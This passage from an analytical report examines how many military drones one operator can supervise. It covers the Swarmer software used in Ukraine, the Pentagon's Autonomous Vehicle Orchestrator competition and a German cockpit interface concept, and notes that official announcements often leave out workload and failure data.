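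Fink and Westlake describe drones that exchange information and divide tasks, while software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. The operator examines what the drones have found, confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. On this description, the drones depend on one another, because one drone's position or loss changes what another should do. The cooperation is mostly loose, however, because the drones can divide tasks and replace a lost drone without having to strike at the same moment.

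The total of 100,000 missions does not show how many drones one operator can supervise, because it leaves out how many drones and operators took part in each mission. Some missions may have used only one drone. Fink and Westlake develop such systems, so they have a commercial interest in presenting the technology as proven. The figure is good evidence that the software is widely used, but weak evidence of how much coordination it has taken over from operators.

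The article gives more detail about work done before a mission. Someone has to check that information about a target is recent and reliable and gives the right location, because operators may have little chance to correct it once the drones encounter jamming. Ukrainian forces have developed practical standards for deciding when information is good enough, though many are specific to one unit, system or type of mission. If analysts do this checking, the operator has fewer doubtful targets to resolve during the flight and may be able to supervise more drones. A fair crew count would then include part of the analysts' time, just as it should include the OFFSET teams' support staff.

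Fink and Westlake name two other platforms for coordinated systems, Auterion's Nemyx and Helsing's Altra. They want NATO to adopt common standards for the information that autonomous systems use, and say that its members do not yet consistently include coordinated autonomy in their doctrine, purchasing and training.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator

The US military wants one piece of software to coordinate vehicles from many manufacturers. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, joined with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to open a competition for this software worth up to $100 million. The software, named the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is meant to turn a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into commands that different vehicles can carry out. DIU (2026) announced a series of increasingly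 complex tests, and companies that fail one will drop out.

The starting ratio of drones to operators was far lower than in the OFFSET exercises. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that each drone needed at least one trained operator to direct it by remote control during all but the most basic tasks. The tests were to begin within ten days of a company's selection and continue over about six months.

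On 19 November 2026, the Department of War announced that it had advanced the programme, which it describes as letting a single operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reproduces the main points. An officer involved in the programme said the software would reduce operators' workload, but the announcement gave no workload measurements or number of vehicles. The department will publish the results when the competition ends. Until then, one operator for a mixed fleet remains a goal that companies are testing. The announcement does not discuss use in combat.

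The department also did not explain how far the vehicles will depend on one another. The Warfare Group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wants operators to state in plain language the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities. If the software can work out from such an order which vehicle goes where and when, one instruction could replace the separate adjustments otherwise needed to synchronise the vehicles. If it only translates orders for individual vehicles, operators will still have to coordinate those orders themselves. Speaking an order in 4 seconds instead of entering it by hand in 12 would let an operator direct more vehicles, but the operator might still have to change the other vehicles' orders when one runs late.

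Plain-language orders may also give the operator new things to check. An instruction such as "arrive together" does not specify how close together the vehicles should arrive, or which should wait if one is late. The operator has to confirm that the software has interpreted the order correctly, and Donovan insists that the person must always know what the system is doing and why. For a mixed fleet, this could mean checking several vehicles' parts of the plan after every order. If checking took about 4 seconds per vehicle, as planning did in Carretta and colleagues' cooperative mode, the operator would need about two minutes to check a single order to 30 vehicles.

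In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, German researchers Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) present an interface concept for managing several uncrewed aircraft from a fighter cockpit. They believe people will remain essential for setting objectives and priorities and for decisions that require human judgement. A fighter's crew must also manage its own aircraft, so it may not be able to supervise as many drones as an operator at a ground station. The concept is at an earlier stage than the Pentagon's competition or the software in Ukraine.

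| System | Stage reached | Aim | How the vehicles depend on one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scerri and colleagues' search munitions | Simulation with 200 munitions | Hundreds or thousands under a few operators | Shared information and assigned roles |
| Hunter and killer aircraft | Flight demonstration with three aircraft | A strike capability under a local commander | Killer waits for a hunter and the operator |
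| Swarmer's software | Combat, with more than 100,000 missions supported | Common NATO standards for such systems | Shared information and divided tasks |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Competition, with results still to come | One operator for a mixed fleet | Not specified |
| Ernst and colleagues' cockpit interface | Design concept | Several drones managed from a fighter | Not specified |

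Announcements and company accounts of military systems seldom include operators' workload, error rates or failed missions, which can make a span of control look larger than it is. If an operator directs eight drones but typically loses contact with two and leaves another idle, a press release could truthfully report eight, although only five are performing acceptably. Armed forces have reason to hide failures that an opponent could learn from. They could still publish results from exercises, as the OFFSET researchers did, including how often the vehicles missed their planned timing and how long the operator took to repair the plan.
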